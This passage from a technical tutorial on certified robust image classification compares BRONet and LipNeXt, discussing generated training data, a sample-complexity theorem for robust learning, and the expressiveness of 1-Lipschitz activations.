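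### How much the training data matters

Training on generated images makes a much larger difference than any of these changes. With 4 million of them, BRONet's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 70.6% to 78.3%. With 1 million, its CIFAR-100 score rose from 40.2% to 49.1%. The CIFAR-10 gain of 7.7 points is four times the gap between the best and worst layers in the layer swap.

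Generated images help much less than real ones. Adding 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images makes the set about 80 times as large, or more than six doublings. Brau and colleagues cite a gain of 5% per doubling for real images, so the 7.7-point gain is roughly what tripling the real training set would give. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different networks.

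The generated images also carry some outside information. Hu and colleagues, whose generated CIFAR-10 images are also used to train later networks, trained their generator only on CIFAR-10. But they then scored each generated image with a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Certified accuracies with and without generated data therefore belong in separate tables.

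In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Their example uses inputs with d entries. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary yes-or-no function of them. The last entry is tiny, and its sign also gives the label.

A classifier that uses only the last entry is always right, but a tiny perturbation can set that entry to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function instead. The labels of different combinations are unrelated, so the classifier can only guess for combinations not in its training data. If d is at least 7 more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of training examples, the examples cover at most one combination in 64. The average robust accuracy is then below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

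Real images are much more regular than this, so the theorem does not determine how many of them a robust classifier needs. But they contain the same kind of fragile clue. When Prach and Lampert kept only directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary, an ordinary classifier could still reach high accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use those directions, because a small perturbation can overwrite the information in them.

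Researchers disagree about whether data or capacity limits certified accuracy more. Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant restricts what a network can fit, so the network cannot give every image a large margin. Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading Lipschitz networks underfit more often than they overfit. Prach and Lampert found instead that architectures built for robustness can fit the training images robustly, but that this robustness does not generalize to new images.

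Network size may reconcile these findings. LipNeXt began to overfit the CIFAR datasets only as it grew, so small networks may be limited by their capacity and large ones by the amount of training data.

### Whether a better activation would help

The activation is another candidate for the bottleneck. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, prove that networks made of 1-Lipschitz linear layers and MaxMin cannot represent this simple zigzag:

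- x + 1 for x below −1/2;
- −x for x between −1/2 and 1/2;
- x − 1 for x above 1/2.

Between −x and x, the average slope of this zigzag function is 1 − 1/x for large x, which approaches 1. To match it, a network must preserve almost all of the distance between two far-apart inputs. MaxMin is an absolute value in rotated coordinates, and an absolute value folds any coordinate that grows with x, which brings distant inputs closer together. The network can avoid this loss only by applying absolute values to coordinates that do not change with x. The whole network would then be linear, so it could not represent the zigzag.

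The proposed replacement, the N-activation, is a zigzag function with two trainable corners. Networks of width 2 that use it can represent every continuous, piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with one input, one output and finitely many pieces.

In certified image classification, however, Prach and Lampert describe the N-activation only as a competitive replacement for MaxMin. The differences between activations in LipNeXt are also small. MaxMin's limitations therefore do not seem to be the main constraint on image classifiers.

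### Results in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt, the most recent image-classification architecture that Brau and colleagues describe in their October 2026 tutorial, scores higher than BRONet on all four standard datasets. The table compares the two without generated images, with BRONet using the annealing loss.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
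| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 21.8% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
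| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | no result |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | no result |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt leads BRONet at 36/255 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Making LipNeXt four times as large adds 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 points. On the CIFAR datasets, most of the larger LipNeXt's improvement over BRONet therefore comes from scale. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the larger LipNeXt is 2.6 points worse than the smaller one.

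The layer alone does not account for the lead that remains at equal size. LipNeXt also uses a different optimizer, activation and method of mixing pixels, and BRONet is not built only from BRO layers. BRONet's first convolution is an ordinary one constrained through the loss. The ImageNet version has six more of these and only eight BRO convolutions.

Training on generated images raises the CIFAR scores again. At a radius of 36/255, BRONet reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 49.1% on CIFAR-100. LipNeXt reached 79.2% and 51.2% with 256 million parameters, and 81.7% and 55.2% with 512 million.

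The 55.2% figure looks odd next to the same network's other CIFAR-100 results. The network's accuracy falls by 8.4 points between radius 0 and 36/255, then by 16.0 points between 36/255 and 72/255. For the smaller LipNeXt, the two drops are 10.9 and 12.7 points. The figure may be correct, but it could also be a misprint.

On ImageNet, extra training data can substitute for many more parameters. With 2 million generated images, BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, slightly better than the LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters. It was half a percentage point below the LipNeXt with 2 billion, which has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. Hu and colleagues report no LipNeXt result with generated ImageNet images, so the effect of combining the two is unknown.

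For radius 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks with a loss aimed at larger margins. The LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached a certified robust accuracy of 22.4%, but its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the version trained for 36/255. AOL shows the same trade-off between radii on CIFAR-10. The earlier result at this radius was 14.2%, from a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, so the gain of about eight points comes from both a new design and a network about 39 times as large.
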